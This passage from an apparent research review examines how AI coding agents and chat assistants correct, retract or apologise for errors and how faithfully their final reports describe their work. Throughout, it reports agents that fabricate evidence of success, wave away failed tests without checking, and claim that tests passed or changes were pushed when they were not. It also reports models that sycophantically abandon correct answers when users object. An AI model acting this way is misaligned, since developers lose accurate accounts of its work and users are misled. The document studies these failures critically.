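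The 71% represents about 433 successful runs that contained at least one known error. It isn't a correction rate, because it counts runs rather than errors and leaves out failed runs. Adding the 1,184 failed runs gives 1,617 runs with at least one known error, of which 27% succeeded. That isn't a correction rate either, because a run can contain several errors and an agent may have repaired some of them before it failed. About 9% of the decisive errors also came from problems in the environment rather than from the agent's reasoning or ability.

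The researchers also compared how agents reacted when something visibly went wrong:

| | Successful runs | Failed runs |
|---|---|---|
| Received an error signal | 74% | 72% |
| Responded to at least one signal | 92% | 37% |
| Median length of recovery attempt | 5 steps | 12 steps |

The 92% must be a share of the successful runs that received a signal, since only 74% received one. Multiplying the two gives 68% of all successful runs, close to the 71% that recovered from an error. The two figures would be close if most recoveries began with a signal, but the study doesn't link signals to recoveries run by run.

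Failed recovery attempts would tend to be longer than successful ones even if every extra step had the same chance of success, because a successful attempt ends when the agent fixes the error, while a failed one continues until the agent gives up or the run ends. The researchers recommend capping recovery attempts once they exceed the typical successful length. To justify a cap, they would need to show that an agent still trying to recover after, say, ten steps is less likely to succeed in the next few steps than one that has just started.

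Most agents kept working after the point at which the annotators judged the run unrecoverable. The table shows what took up most of their remaining steps:

| Main behaviour | Share of failed runs | Median remaining steps |
|---|---|---|
| Checks that can't change the outcome | 28% | 9 |
| Repairs to the wrong problem | 24% | 21 |
| Immediate end to the run | 18% | 2 |
| More of the same failed approach | 15% | 17 |
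| Claims of success with made-up evidence | 15% | 8 |

Agents that repair the wrong problem are especially likely to mislead a study that measures self-correction by markers, such as editing phrases or rewritten lines. These agents detect that something is wrong and may write "I see the problem" before each new edit, but they never find the cause. They took 39% of all steps that came after a run became unrecoverable. Marker counts could therefore be highest in runs where the agent did not fix the underlying problem.

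Agents fabricated success in 26% of failed runs. The 15% in the table covers only runs in which fabrication was the main behaviour. In 84% of cases, the fabrication began at or after the point where the run became unrecoverable, so the researchers see it as a response to failure rather than a cause.

### Does responding to errors explain success?

The researchers conclude that recovery depends less on whether an error is visible than on whether the agent acts on it. That is plausible, since an agent can't deliberately fix an error it ignores. But the gap between 92% and 37% probably exaggerates the effect, because the researchers sorted the runs by outcome before comparing them.

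An agent that ignores a serious error will usually fail the hidden tests, so its run is counted as failed. The high rate of response to errors among successful runs is therefore partly a result of how the runs are grouped.

The counting rule also lowers the figure for failed runs. In those runs, the researchers counted a response only if it came before the run became unrecoverable, a cutoff that successful runs don't have. The median cutoff was about step 12, while the median first visible sign came at about step 16. Many signals must have come too late for a response to count. In the website example, nothing the agent did after Git's error message at step 23 could have counted.

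Task difficulty could widen the gap further. Suppose agents attempt 100 easy tasks with clear error messages and 100 hard tasks with obscure ones. They respond to an error in 95% of the easy runs and 30% of the hard runs, and they solve 80 of the easy tasks and 20 of the hard ones. Within each group, runs with a response succeed at the same rate as runs without one. Even so, 82% of the successful runs and 43% of the failed runs would include a response.

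Comparing runs on the same task would reduce this problem. *Beyond Resolution Rates* (Mehtiyev and Assunção, 2026) compared run lengths this way, which revealed the reversal mentioned earlier. All 19 agents took more steps on average when they failed, but on the 416 tasks that some agents solved and others didn't, successful runs averaged 44.0 steps and failed runs averaged 39.6.

That comparison still mixes agents of different ability, and stronger agents may take more steps. A better design would run the same agent many times on each task and compare its successes with its failures. The Terminal-Bench data contain at most one run for each combination of model, scaffold and task, so they can't support this design, but they would allow the simpler comparison between different agents on the same task. An experiment could go further by hiding an error message in half of the runs, chosen at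 random.

Two earlier studies also sorted runs by outcome. *Understanding Software Engineering Agents* (Bouzenia and Pradel, 2025) labelled how each result affected the next thought and action in 120 runs by three agents. For one agent, RepairAgent, results had no influence on the next action 6.5% of the time in failed runs and 0.9% in successful ones. It also repeated actions about twice as often in failed runs. The other two agents differed in the same direction. However, there were only about ten successful runs per agent, and RepairAgent used GPT-3.5, a very old model.

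In one of these runs, RepairAgent wrote at step 5 that its fix had worked and all the tests had passed. At step 6 it wrote that the previous fixes had failed and the bug was still there. Bouzenia and Pradel report that the correct patch was already available at step 6, so the second statement was mistaken, though it reads like an honest retraction. The agent had become confused after submitting an empty edit, and it continued until step 38.

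*Understanding Code Agent Behaviour* (Majgaonkar, Fei and colleagues, 2025) studied three agents with models from 2024 and 2025 and found, as mentioned earlier, that failed runs were longer. It also describes a run in which OpenHands misdiagnosed an algebra bug. The agent's fixes produced new and less relevant error messages, which it tried to resolve with more code. Its own tests eventually gave the results it expected, but the patch was still wrong. An agent can therefore respond to one error after another without correcting its original mistake.

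### Errors left over from an earlier stage

Hidden tests are more useful for counting opportunities for self-correction if they run while the agent still has work to do. *FEATUREARC* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) introduces a benchmark of this kind, with 73 tasks that each develop one software feature over two to ten stages. For example, the agent might first add a command that starts a job, then one that waits for the job to finish, then support for uploaded files.

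The agent works in one continuous session and receives instructions for one stage at a time. After each stage, hidden tests check the new behaviour and whether existing features still work. The agent never sees the results. If a stage fails, its code stays in place, and the agent builds the next stage on top of it.

The ten agents used models current in autumn 2026, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. They passed 62.7% of first stages, but only 28.5% of their completed features passed the final tests.

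In 94.9% of stages that followed a failure, the agent never noticed the earlier error. It noticed the error in the other 50 stages and repaired it in 34 of them. These figures imply a total of about 980 stages, so agents repaired an earlier error in roughly 3.5% of them. This rate counts stages rather than errors, so an error in the first of five stages can count as up to four missed opportunities. Only 14 of the 525 runs with a failed stage recovered completely, meaning they passed the final tests.

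More capable agents weren't clearly better at noticing their earlier errors. Claude Opus 5.5 completed the most features but missed earlier errors in 95.2% of stages. Hunyuan 4 Preview had the lowest rate, 90.2%. Tencent developed both Hunyuan and the benchmark, and Hunyuan was one of the three models that labelled the runs, so its small lead needs independent confirmation. The broader finding that agents usually miss earlier errors looks more reliable, because a human reader who hadn't seen the labels agreed with 56 of 60 of them.

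Leftover errors hurt later work. Agents passed the tests of new behaviour in 70.2% of stages after a success and 22.6% after a failure. Wang and colleagues also compared agents at the same stage of the same task, a control missing from the comparison of responses to error signals, and found rates of 72.6% and 29.0%. Differences in ability between agents may still explain part of that gap.

Agents repaired 68% of the errors they noticed. This suggests that noticing is the main obstacle, though the errors they noticed may also have been the easiest to repair. *Debugging the Debuggers* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested a supervising program that examined 257 failed runs and gave the agent guidance for a second attempt. The program identified the main cause in about 168 cases, but the agent succeeded in only 56. These results suggest that agents would leave many errors in place even if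 someone pointed them out, although the successes weren't self-corrections, since the agent had outside help and was making a new attempt.

### Dismissing failed tests

Agents in FeatureArc could write and run their own tests, but the results were a weak predictor of whether the work was right. Agents passed the hidden tests of new behaviour 52.7% of the time when their own last test had passed, and 45.2% of the time when it had failed.

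A common reason is that the agent tests its own misunderstanding. If it misreads the instructions and writes code that rounds prices up instead of down, it will probably write a test that expects prices rounded up. That test passes despite the error. Even when agents' tests covered every requirement of a stage, the code failed the hidden tests 45% of the time.

When a stage ended with a failed test, the agent usually explained the failure away. This happened in 321 of 367 such stages. The agent said either that the failure had nothing to do with its work or that it had been there before. Wang and colleagues sorted the evidence for these claims into three codes:

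- **Supported by a baseline test:** the agent ran the same test on the code from the start of the stage, and it failed there too.
- **Unverified:** the agent made the claim without checking it.
- **Contradicted:** the record of the run shows that the claim is false. For example, the same test might have passed before the agent's edit.

The agent had run the baseline test in only 23 of the 321 stages. Whether an agent ran such a test is a useful category for coding real sessions, since the log usually includes the commands the agent ran. A study can record whether the agent checked its excuse even if nobody knows whether the excuse was true.

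When a task has several stages, the baseline test can miss that the agent caused a failure. Suppose an agent breaks the invoice export in stage one. In stage two it sees the export test fail, runs the test on the code from the start of that stage, and finds that it failed there too. The agent can truthfully say that the failure existed before stage two, and the baseline test will mark this claim as supported. Only a baseline run from before the agent's first edit would show that the agent caused the failure.

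An unverified dismissal may be correct. Of the 367 stages that ended with a failed test, about 166 passed the hidden tests of new behaviour and 201 didn't. Agents dismissed the failure in all but 46 stages, so at least 155 of the 321 dismissals came in stages with faulty new behaviour. In some of those stages, the dismissed test may have been unrelated to the fault.

### Errors with and without a signal

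The two main studies seem to disagree because they measure different errors. In one, 71% of successful runs recovered from an error, while in the other, agents failed to notice earlier errors in 94.9% of stages. Weaker models don't explain the difference, because the lower rate of correction comes from the newer models.

The Terminal-Bench figure includes any error an agent made and repaired during a successful run. Many of these errors probably produced a signal, such as an error message or a failed test. The FeatureArc figure includes only errors that remained when the agent finished a stage. By then, the agent had usually dealt with the errors its own tests and commands exposed. The rest often produced no signal, and the next set of instructions didn't mention them.

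The same agent could produce both results. Suppose it makes 100 errors while building the first stage. Ninety cause error messages, and it repairs them all. The other ten are silent and remain in the code. During the next stage, it finds and repairs one of the ten. It has now corrected 91% of its errors, but a study that starts with the failed stage will report that it missed 90%.

Some of FeatureArc's results support this explanation. Of the stages that followed a failed stage, 713 still ended with the agent's own test passing. If these belong to the same group of about 980, that is 73%, almost exactly the share across all stages. So the agents' own tests usually gave them no reason to look back at earlier stages.

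Agents could easily have found some of the remaining errors by rereading the instructions. In 236 stages, the hidden tests couldn't compile against the agent's code, often because a function or other named element was missing. About three-quarters of the missing names appeared in the instructions for the current or an earlier stage, but the agents' own tests never used them.

An experiment in *Failure as a Process* separates errors visible in an agent's behaviour from errors visible only when someone compares the work with the instructions. The researchers gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 the opening steps of 600 runs, cut off at various points, and asked whether each run had reached a point where it could no longer succeed. The model recognised 18.2% of the runs that had reached that point when it was given only the task's name, and 28.8% when it was also given the main requirements.

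The requirements raised detection from 3% to 22% when the agent had neglected an explicit requirement, but only from 38% to 42% for problems in the environment, such as a blocked download. Telling an agent to reread its instructions before it finishes might also expose some silent errors, although the model in this experiment still missed most of them.

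## What chat logs show about retractions and apologies

Most chats have no equivalent of the hidden tests that can expose a coding agent's error even if nobody mentions it. If an assistant first dates the Peace of Westphalia to 1684 and later to 1648, the log contains two dates and perhaps an apology, but a researcher has to look up the treaty to learn that the second is right. Many claims take longer to check, and some, such as whether a cover letter sounds too formal, have no settled answer.

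A user's silence at the end of a chat isn't good evidence that the assistant's answer worked, either. *User Misconceptions of LLM-Based Conversational Programming Assistants* (2025), which examines programming chats from WildChat, points out that people may leave because they got what they wanted or because they gave up.

### What counts as a retraction

An assistant retracts a claim when it identifies something it said earlier, withdraws it and replaces it. "The treaty dates from 1648, not 1684 as I wrote above" does all three. Some other replies look similar:

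- **Softening the claim.** "Most sources say 1684, although some differ" weakens the claim but doesn't withdraw it.
- **Changing the subject.** "What matters more is why the war ended" leaves the wrong date standing.
- **Giving in.** The assistant abandons a right answer because the user objected.

Giving in is the hardest of these to detect, because it differs from a real correction only in that the original claim was true. In both cases, the assistant identifies, withdraws and replaces a claim.

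In an invented example, a user asks whether Rome or New York is further north. The assistant says New York. The user writes, "Are you sure? I thought it was the other one," and the assistant replies, "You're right, I apologise for the mistake. It's Rome." Rome is further north by just over one degree of latitude, so the retraction corrects a real error, but the assistant made it only after the user questioned the answer.

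Now suppose the assistant first says Rome, the user sends the same objection, and the assistant replies, "You're right, I apologise for the mistake. It's New York." This is a capitulation. The apology is the same in both versions, so a reader who didn't know the latitudes couldn't tell the capitulation from the correction.

Researchers often call such capitulation sycophancy, meaning agreement with the user at the expense of the truth. In *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026), an LLM judge labels a reply sycophantic if the assistant agrees that the user was right and abandons its earlier position. This rule works in the experiment because the user's claim is always false. In real logs, it would also label the retraction about Rome sycophantic. The judge can also answer "neither" when a reply contradicts itself or takes no clear side, and a judge of real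 logs would need that option too.

### Retractions without an objection

No one appears to have published a count of how often assistants retract claims unprompted in WildChat or in LMSYS-Chat-1M, another public collection of about a million conversations. It's unclear whether any AI company has counted such retractions in its own traffic.

The closest evidence comes from an experiment by Yang and Jia (2025), *When Do LLMs Admit Their Mistakes?* They asked three small models questions that often produce wrong answers, such as "Name a politician who was born in New York City." They kept a wrong answer only if the model's replies to separate questions contradicted it. For example, a model might answer "Hillary Clinton" but name a different birthplace when asked where she was born. They then let the model continue writing after its wrong answer to see whether it would take the answer back.

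The table shows how often the models did so:

| Model | People with a given birthplace and profession | Children of celebrities |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 25.8% | 14.8% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 11.2% | 2.9% |
| Olmo 2 7B | 13.2% | 1.5% |

These rates are low even though Yang and Jia used a generous definition. A model only had to acknowledge that its answer was wrong, without supplying a right one. When the models did retract, they usually had reason to, since 77% to 99% of retractions followed a wrong answer. (The share could be lower in ordinary use, where more of the answers may be right.)

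A model can't retract an answer if it stops writing right after giving it. Llama stopped there in 74% of the birthplace examples. Qwen did so in only 0.3% but still retracted less often than Llama, so continuing to write isn't enough to produce a retraction.

The researchers also trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activity, to estimate whether the model was treating a statement as true. The probe predicted retractions better than it predicted whether the answer was right. When the researchers shifted the activity towards "false", the models retracted more than 70% of their answers, including right ones. Shifting it towards "true" almost eliminated retractions. So in these models, a retraction depends on an internal estimate that the answer is wrong, but that estimate is often mistaken.

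These results don't give a retraction rate for current assistants, because the models are small and old, the questions were chosen to cause errors, and the study left out reasoning models, which retract much more often.

### Apologies in students' chats

In *How students (really) use ChatGPT*, Ammari, Chen and colleagues (2025) counted something close to retractions in real conversations. They paid 36 undergraduates at a US university $10 each to donate their complete ChatGPT histories, which contained 10,536 messages in 1,631 chats from December 2022 to January 2024.

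Two researchers developed 42 codes by reading 1,882 messages, and GPT-4o then assigned one code to every message. The code "Apologies" covers replies in which ChatGPT explicitly acknowledges an earlier mistake, usually with words such as "I apologize". The researchers used each week's code counts to predict how much a student would use ChatGPT the following week.

Apologies were the strongest positive predictor of a student's interactions the next week. With the other counts held fixed, a student whose apology count was one standard deviation higher had about 31 more interactions (coefficient 30.75). The next strongest predictor, help with applying a theory to a problem, had a coefficient of 17.52. Ammari and colleagues suggest that students get satisfaction from seeing a failed exchange repaired, beyond the value of the corrected answer.

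The result is about engagement, not accuracy. A student who keeps getting wrong answers may have to send more messages, and a heavy assignment could produce both more apologies this week and more messages next week. Apologies also weren't among the significant predictors in the study's other model, which estimated how long students kept using ChatGPT. (That model had 23 predictors for 36 students, so its results deserve little weight either way.)

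A more basic problem is that the apology code overlaps with another code. The codebook lists "You are correct, I apologize for the mistake earlier" as an example of an apology, and the same sentence followed by a corrected answer as an example of "Unintended or Inconsistent Answers", which has a coefficient of −9.37. If GPT-4o had to choose between the two codes when both fit, part of the contrast between them may come from how it chose. The published agreement figures don't settle this because they cover only the five broad categories, not the individual codes.

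These apologies can also be mistaken for spontaneous corrections. A summary table in the paper describes ChatGPT as naming its own error and supplying the correction "unprompted", but in the examples students objected first. In one, ChatGPT gave the mean of some scores as 11, then apologised and agreed when the student asked "isnt it 12.167?". In another, it marked three out of four statements as true but gave the total as two, then apologised when the student asked whether the total should be three.

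In both cases the student found the error and supplied the right answer, so ChatGPT only had to agree. In a third case, a student asked whether it mattered that the number 6 belonged to two sets in a counting problem. ChatGPT agreed that it did and began to rework the solution. All three corrections were prompted, but only the last is evidence of whether the model could repair the error itself.

In other chats, the model apologises repeatedly but never fixes the problem. In a 91-turn conversation about assembly code, ChatGPT apologised in 15 turns without producing a working fix, and the student gave up. The researchers acknowledge that their count can't distinguish these apologies from ones that come with a correction.

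A 141-turn session with another student shows that an apology is weak evidence of a correction. The student was submitting deliberately faulty commands in R, a statistics language, along with course questions. On a question about a null hypothesis, ChatGPT gave the right answer, (b), but the student insisted on (a). When the student asked again, ChatGPT wrote "I apologize for any confusion in my previous responses" and switched to (a). It later returned to (b), then accepted (a) again and ended with that wrong answer.

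About a hundred turns later, the student tried the same tactic with a misspelled file extension. ChatGPT wrote "I apologize for any confusion, but" and kept its correct answer. It had used almost the same phrase earlier in the session when it gave in.

The session also includes a correction that ChatGPT missed. ChatGPT wrongly said that variable names in R can't begin with a dot. The student replied "its fine its right", meaning that the command was correct, but ChatGPT took this as thanks. The log contains no apology, so a search for apologies would skip it.

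### What an apology adds

In *Chatbot apologies*, Magnus, Buccella and D'Cruz (2025) argue that chatbots can't really apologise. Apologising means doing something, such as taking responsibility, not just stating a fact. It requires first-person attitudes and moral agency, which they think chatbots lack. They call a chatbot's apology "bullshit", a term philosophers use for words produced without concern for the truth, and compare it to a bank's recorded "We apologize for the delay".

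Anyone counting corrections could mistakenly include an apology that corrects nothing. In one example, a user opened a conversation with Microsoft Copilot by saying that an answer from another day had been wrong and had cost them $130. Copilot said it was really sorry. The transcript contains no earlier answer, so Copilot had nothing to identify or withdraw and no way to know whether the error had happened.

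Another example is closer to a retraction. A chatbot running a Llama model said it couldn't link to its sources and suggested that links might infringe copyright. When the user objected, it said that its training data didn't include web addresses and that it "shouldn't have made any claims about copyright infringement". The chatbot identified and withdrew a claim, though its new explanation may not have been any more accurate.

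Magnus and colleagues grant, for the sake of argument, that people can treat a chatbot's statements as testimony, because a statement can guide them to facts about the world. They deny that pretending an apology is sincere has a similar use. A researcher counting corrections can accept both points and still check whether "The mean is 12.167, not 11" is true, while ignoring the apology before it.

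The probe results suggest that some retractions depend on more than habitual wording, but they don't refute the argument, because an internal estimate that an answer is false isn't regret or responsibility.

People do care how a chatbot apologises. Ashktorab, Buccella and colleagues (2025), in *Who's Sorry Now*, tested this in a preregistered experiment with 162 online participants. Each participant read short chats in which a user called Alice caught a chatbot in an error, then chose between two apologies. There were three kinds of error:

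- a reservation time in the wrong time zone;
- an invented research citation;
- a gender-biased career suggestion.

The apologies also came in three kinds. A rote apology was only "I'm sorry", an explanatory one added a cause, and an empathic one described the harm to Alice. The same correction followed all three.

Participants preferred explanatory apologies overall and for the reservation error. For the biased suggestion, they preferred empathic ones, and some felt that the explanation, which blamed training data, was an excuse. For the invented citation, no preference was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

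All three versions contained the same correction, so they should count equally as retractions. A reader or LLM judge looking for convincing contrition would probably score them differently. The explanations could also mislead. The researchers wrote them, so participants had no reason to ask whether they were true, whereas the Llama chatbot gave an explanation that it soon had to withdraw.

Alice's satisfaction is also poor evidence that a correction is right. After catching the invented citation, she accepts a replacement with "Yes, that sounds right." The replacement is a real paper, but nothing in the chat shows that she checked. In a real log, a user could give the same reply to a second invented citation.

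### Answers changed under challenge

Experiments can avoid some of these problems by using questions with known answers. In the 2023 FlipFlop experiment, Laban and colleagues challenged ten models with lines such as "Are you sure?" *Not One Belief* (2026) summarises the result: even that question made models change their answers and lowered their accuracy.

Newer models differ widely in how they respond to "Are you sure?" *Certainty robustness* (2026) tested this by asking models that after each of 200 questions. GPT-5.2 fell from 133 right answers to 67, so it abandoned at least 66 right answers, or about half. Claude Sonnet 4.5 went from 131 to 132, correcting 10 wrong answers and changing 9 right ones to wrong ones.

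Sonnet's correction rate was therefore about 14% and its false-correction rate about 7%. On easier questions, with fewer wrong answers to correct, the same rates would have lowered its accuracy.

Some studies measure only whether models abandon correct answers when challenged. *Who Flips?* (2026) challenges only answers that were right at the start, and it acknowledges that it doesn't test whether a good argument can correct a wrong one. A model that never changed its answer would get a perfect score.

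Studies that track both right answers becoming wrong and wrong answers becoming right disagree about whether it helps to challenge a model without giving it new information. *Not One Belief* found that such challenges made right answers wrong but didn't correct wrong ones. According to *Room to Reconsider* (2026), the balance depends on how much the model may write before it answers again, and these challenges can lead to self-correction if it has room to reason. The type of question may explain the difference. *Not One Belief* deals with short factual answers, and a model can't work out a date it never learned, though it can redo a calculation.

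*Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy* (Huang and Zhang, 2026) provides the most detailed comparison, using about 760,000 controlled replays with eleven models. In each replay, a model saw a question, an answer it had already given and a line of pushback, and then answered again. A control replay left out the pushback, which matters because models sometimes change their answers just because they are asked again. Claude Haiku 4.5 did so up to 26% of the time on longer arithmetic problems.

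Part of the study used arithmetic problems with two possible answers. The researchers compared how often pushback made a model abandon wrong answers and right ones. They also noted whether its reply showed new work, defined as at least three intermediate values. The table gives results for a user who was fairly confident of the opposite answer:

| Percentage points | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Claude Haiku 4.5 |
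|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers abandoned minus right answers abandoned | +51.1 | −16.5 |
| Extra changes of answer, with new work shown | +29.7 | +12.3 |
| Extra changes of answer, with no new work shown | +2.2 | +51.3 |

Sonnet usually redid the calculation before changing its answer, and it abandoned wrong answers much more often than right ones. Haiku usually changed its answer without redoing anything, and it abandoned right answers more often. A single figure for changed answers would hide this difference. In one case, Haiku had worked through 54 rounds of a problem and reached the right side. After the pushback, it said it was recalculating, but it showed no calculation and gave a new wrong value.

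When labeling real chats, it is therefore useful to record whether the model shows its work, at least for questions that involve calculation. Shown work doesn't prove that the model corrected its error, since it can recalculate badly. The two-answer format also makes correction look easier than it is, because any model that abandons the wrong answer automatically gives the right one.

A model can be less likely to abandon a wrong answer when the conversation already includes the working behind it. Huang and Zhang gave Sonnet 4.6 a derivation with one corrupted step and then disputed the answer. The model abandoned the wrong answer 29 to 41 percentage points less often than when it saw only the wrong value, depending on the wording. It still corrected the faulty derivation in 38% to 57% of replies, and it abandoned a sound one in 4% to 6%.

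How the user objects also matters. On moral questions, which had no agreed right answer, the researchers found that how often a model gave way to an opposing opinion was almost unrelated to how often it gave way to a bare challenge. GPT-5 mini changed its verdict 38.1 points more often than in the control when the user stated a fairly confident opinion, but only 4.7 points more often when the user mildly disputed the answer. A study of real chats should therefore record whether the user proposed another answer or only expressed doubt.

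Unlike a scripted challenge, a real user's objection is also evidence that the answer is wrong, because people presumably object more often to wrong answers. Suppose an assistant gives 1,000 answers, of which 200 are wrong, and users object to 40% of the wrong answers and 5% of the right ones. That makes 80 justified objections and 40 unjustified ones. If users supply the right answer with every justified objection, an assistant that agrees with everyone will make 80 correct retractions and 40 incorrect ones. Two-thirds of its apologies will come with a real correction, although it never checked anything. To detect this, a researcher has to compare how often the assistant retracts after justified and unjustified objections, which here is 100% for both.

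## What agents say about their own mistakes in final reports

A developer who leaves an agent to work alone may read only its final report. In the invoice example, that report left out an error the agent had already fixed. Another agent might send a similar report while the export is still broken.

### Four cases

An agent can repair an error or leave it in place, and its final report can mention the error or omit it. The invoice session could therefore have ended in four ways:

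| | Final report | Invoice export |
|---|---|---|
| Repaired and reported | "Week numbers now work. My first version broke the invoice export, so I fixed that too." | Works |
| Repaired, not mentioned | "Week numbers now work." | Works |
| Left in place, reported | "Week numbers now work, but my change broke the invoice export and I haven't fixed it." | Broken |
| Left in place, not mentioned | "Week numbers now work." | Broken |

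Someone who reads only the messages can't tell whether the agent fixed a mistake it didn't mention, because it may write the same sentence either way. They also can't verify any repair the agent reports.

Someone who reads only an agent's actions can see whether it fixed an error, but not whether it told the user about it. Suppose two agents each make 100 errors and fix 60. In their final reports, the first mentions 35 of its 40 remaining errors, and the second mentions 5. Both have a correction rate of 60%, but the first leaves its users with 5 unreported errors and the second with 35.

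Not mentioning a repaired error usually does less harm than not mentioning an unrepaired one, since few developers want to hear about every mistyped variable name. But an agent that deletes a data file and restores it from last week's backup should say so.

Some reports don't fit the table neatly. An agent may claim a repair it never made, or mention a failed test but deny that its own work caused the failure. In the stages that Wang and colleagues examined, agents usually dismissed failed tests this way. A report of this second kind gives the developer something to investigate, but the agent doesn't admit a mistake, so the report needs its own label.

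### Equal skill, unequal candour

Models that are about equally good at a task can differ greatly in how often they admit failure. In *When Do Models Admit They Are Wrong?*, Feng, Goodman and colleagues (2026) trained the same small model 20 times, each with a different random seed, on an arithmetic game in which it had to combine four numbers to reach a target. The model had already had some training in reporting failures, but the researchers now rewarded only right answers.

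The 20 resulting models solved between 34% and 49% of the problems and admitted between 26% and 90% of their failures. They ended some of the other failed attempts without comment, and in 9% to 28% of all failures, depending on the training run, they presented a wrong answer as correct.

These models are tiny by current standards, and the detector matched set phrases, so the percentages don't apply to coding agents. But the results are a good reason not to infer how candid an agent is from its success rate, and not to assume that a new version reports its failures as often as the last one did.

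Feng and colleagues also note that they can't tell whether a model that doesn't mention an error missed it or recognised it. Coding logs can narrow this down. If a test failed and the agent never reran it, the agent at least had the information it needed to recognise the error.

Asking a model for a separate report can produce admissions that its main answer lacks. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes a version of GPT-5 Thinking trained to report, when asked, whether it had followed its instructions. In one example, a user wanted a letter whose sentences alternated between 12 and 18 words. The model labelled its sentences "(12)" and "(18)" but got the counts wrong, then admitted this in its confession.

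On tests designed to provoke misbehaviour, the model broke an instruction and didn't confess 4.4% of the time on average. Read literally, that is a share of all responses, so the share of violations it didn't confess would be higher. For example, if the model broke instructions in 20% of responses, it would have failed to confess 22% of its violations. Because the model was asked for these confessions, they don't show what a model would volunteer in a final report.

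### How much of the log a report covers

For real coding sessions, Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich compared what agents planned, did and reported in 5,851 SWE-chat sessions. Their method has four steps:

1. They treat the last reply in the session as the final report. The plan comes from the agent's task lists, its thinking text and earlier replies with phrases such as "I'll" or "let me".
2. A language model, Claude Haiku 4.5, splits the plan into intended actions and the report into separate claims.
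3. A program sorts the planned actions, the logged tool calls and the claims into the six action types described earlier.
4. The program matches each claim to at most one logged action. If the claim names a file or command, a rule picks the first log entry that contains the name. A language model handles most of the remaining claims.

Omission is then the share of logged actions that no claim refers to:

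omission = 1 − (actions matched by a claim) / (all actions in the log).

In the library example, the agent might report, "I changed `charge()` to leave out Sundays. All 14 tests pass." These two claims match two of the ten logged steps. The report leaves out the other eight, including the failed first approach, so omission is 80%.

Across the 5,115 sessions with a usable report and log, the reports omitted an average of 90.6% of the agent's actions. This share was only 1.6 percentage points higher in sessions where the developer later changed or removed the agent's code, after adjusting for session and report length.

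Much of this omission is because the reports are short, as the researchers partly acknowledge. The median session had 59 actions, and the median report made four claims. Each claim can match only one action, so a report with four claims about 59 actions omits at least 93% of them. If an agent edits one file six times and reports the change in one sentence, this measure counts five of the edits as omitted.

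The omission measure also undercounts what the developer was told, because it compares only the last message with the log of the whole session. If a developer makes five requests and the agent reports on each one, the measure includes the actions from all five requests but only the fifth report.

To estimate how much of the log a reader could reconstruct, the researchers gave Claude Haiku 4.5 only the final report and asked it to list the types of action the report implied. They compared each list with the log using F1, a score from 0 to 1 that penalises wrong and missing entries. The average score was 0.20, which they describe as recovering about a fifth of the log.

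Report length also limits this score. Someone who lists four actions out of 59, all correct, gets an F1 of 2 × 4 / (4 + 59), or 0.13. The model was also instructed not to add actions that a competent agent would plausibly have taken, whereas a human reader could guess, for example, that the agent had read a file before editing it.

### Reports that follow the plan

The same study tested whether reports describe what the agent planned instead of what it did. For a report R and another sequence X, the researchers calculate

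C(R, X) = LCS(R, X) / |R|,

where |R| is the number of steps in the report and LCS is the length of the longest series of steps that appears in the same order in both. They then subtract C(R, log) from C(R, plan). A positive result means that the report is closer to the plan. (They call this the "repair index", but it has nothing to do with repairing code.)

Suppose an agent plans to read a file, edit it and run the tests. It reads the file and edits it twice but never runs the tests. In its report, it says that it edited the file and ran the tests. Both reported steps are in the plan, but only one is in the log, so the index is 1 − 0.5 = 0.5.

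The median index was zero across 2,327 sessions, so reports weren't generally closer to the plan. But the index rose as the agent's actions departed further from the plan (rank correlation 0.55). Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich conclude that reports drift back toward the plan when the agent abandons it.

Part of that trend is built into the formula. If the log contains every planned step in order, any part of the report that matches the plan must also match the log, so the index can't be positive. The further the log departs from the plan, the higher the index can go. So some of the trend would probably appear even if agents ignored their plans when writing their reports. The researchers controlled for the lengths of the three records, but that doesn't remove this effect. Pairing each plan and log with a report from another session would show how much of the trend remains.

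These results suggest that final reports omit most of the corrections agents make while working. A report makes about four claims, roughly a third of them about outcomes, so it is unlikely to mention an edit that the agent made and reverted half an hour earlier. The paper doesn't measure this directly, because it doesn't identify errors or repairs in the log. Agents might also mention corrections more or less often than routine steps.

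The index also cannot detect most changes of approach. The library agent first edited `late_days()` and then switched to `charge()`. If it reported only the edit it had originally planned, the report would be false, but the program would still record a "write" in the plan, the log and the report.

### Claims that the log doesn't support

Some final reports falsely claim success, which is different from leaving out a mistake. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich checked a sample of claims by hand. One agent had written "All tests pass" after only searching the text of the test files, without running them. Another had reported pushing its changes to the remote repository, but the log contained no push.

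Developers often notice when an agent misreports the status of its own work. Of the breakdowns Tang and colleagues collected, 22.58% involved such misreporting. In one session, a developer asked an agent to check, item by item, that a feature was complete. The agent replied that all ten tasks were done and the feature worked. The developer then tried to add an IP address and got an error about a missing database column.

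False reports made up a growing share of breakdowns between February 2025 and April 2026, but breakdowns per user turn fell, so false reports may not have become more common. For example, if breakdowns fell from 100 to 60 per 1,000 turns and the share with false reports rose from 20% to 25%, false reports would fall from 20 to 15 per 1,000 turns.

The rise in false reports as a share of breakdowns is uncertain. It was statistically significant overall but not within either editor or command-line sessions alone. False reports account for more of the breakdowns on the command line (26.66%) than in editors (20.36%), and command-line sessions are concentrated in the later months, so the changing mix of sessions may explain part of the rise.

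Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, started from 1,221 of these annotations that came from SWE-chat. They kept cases in which a user challenged a claim and the agent then admitted or corrected it, and compared each claim with the session's records. They call a claim unfaithful if the records contradict it or if it goes beyond what they support. They were able to classify 339 claims:

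| Type of claim | Number | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Overstated success | 235 (69.3%) | The agent wrote "Done" after pushing its work to the wrong repository. |
| Misreported observations | 45 (13.3%) | The agent reported 14 open to-do items when there were 10. |
| Faulty technical explanations | 42 (12.4%) | The agent presented a guess about why audio was silent as the established cause. |
| Misattributed evidence | 28 (8.3%) | The agent said a fix was in a pull request (a proposed set of changes) that had merged before the fix existed. |

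(Some claims belong to more than one type.)

In many of these cases, the agent had done real work and its checks had passed. The agent in the first example had merged the changes and passed 225 tests before writing "Done". Another agent tested a rebuilt plugin with a stand-in for the real program. The plugin started in 19 milliseconds, and the agent assured the user that it would start normally, but it hung on the user's next attempt. Both reports would pass a rule that only checks whether tests ran and passed.

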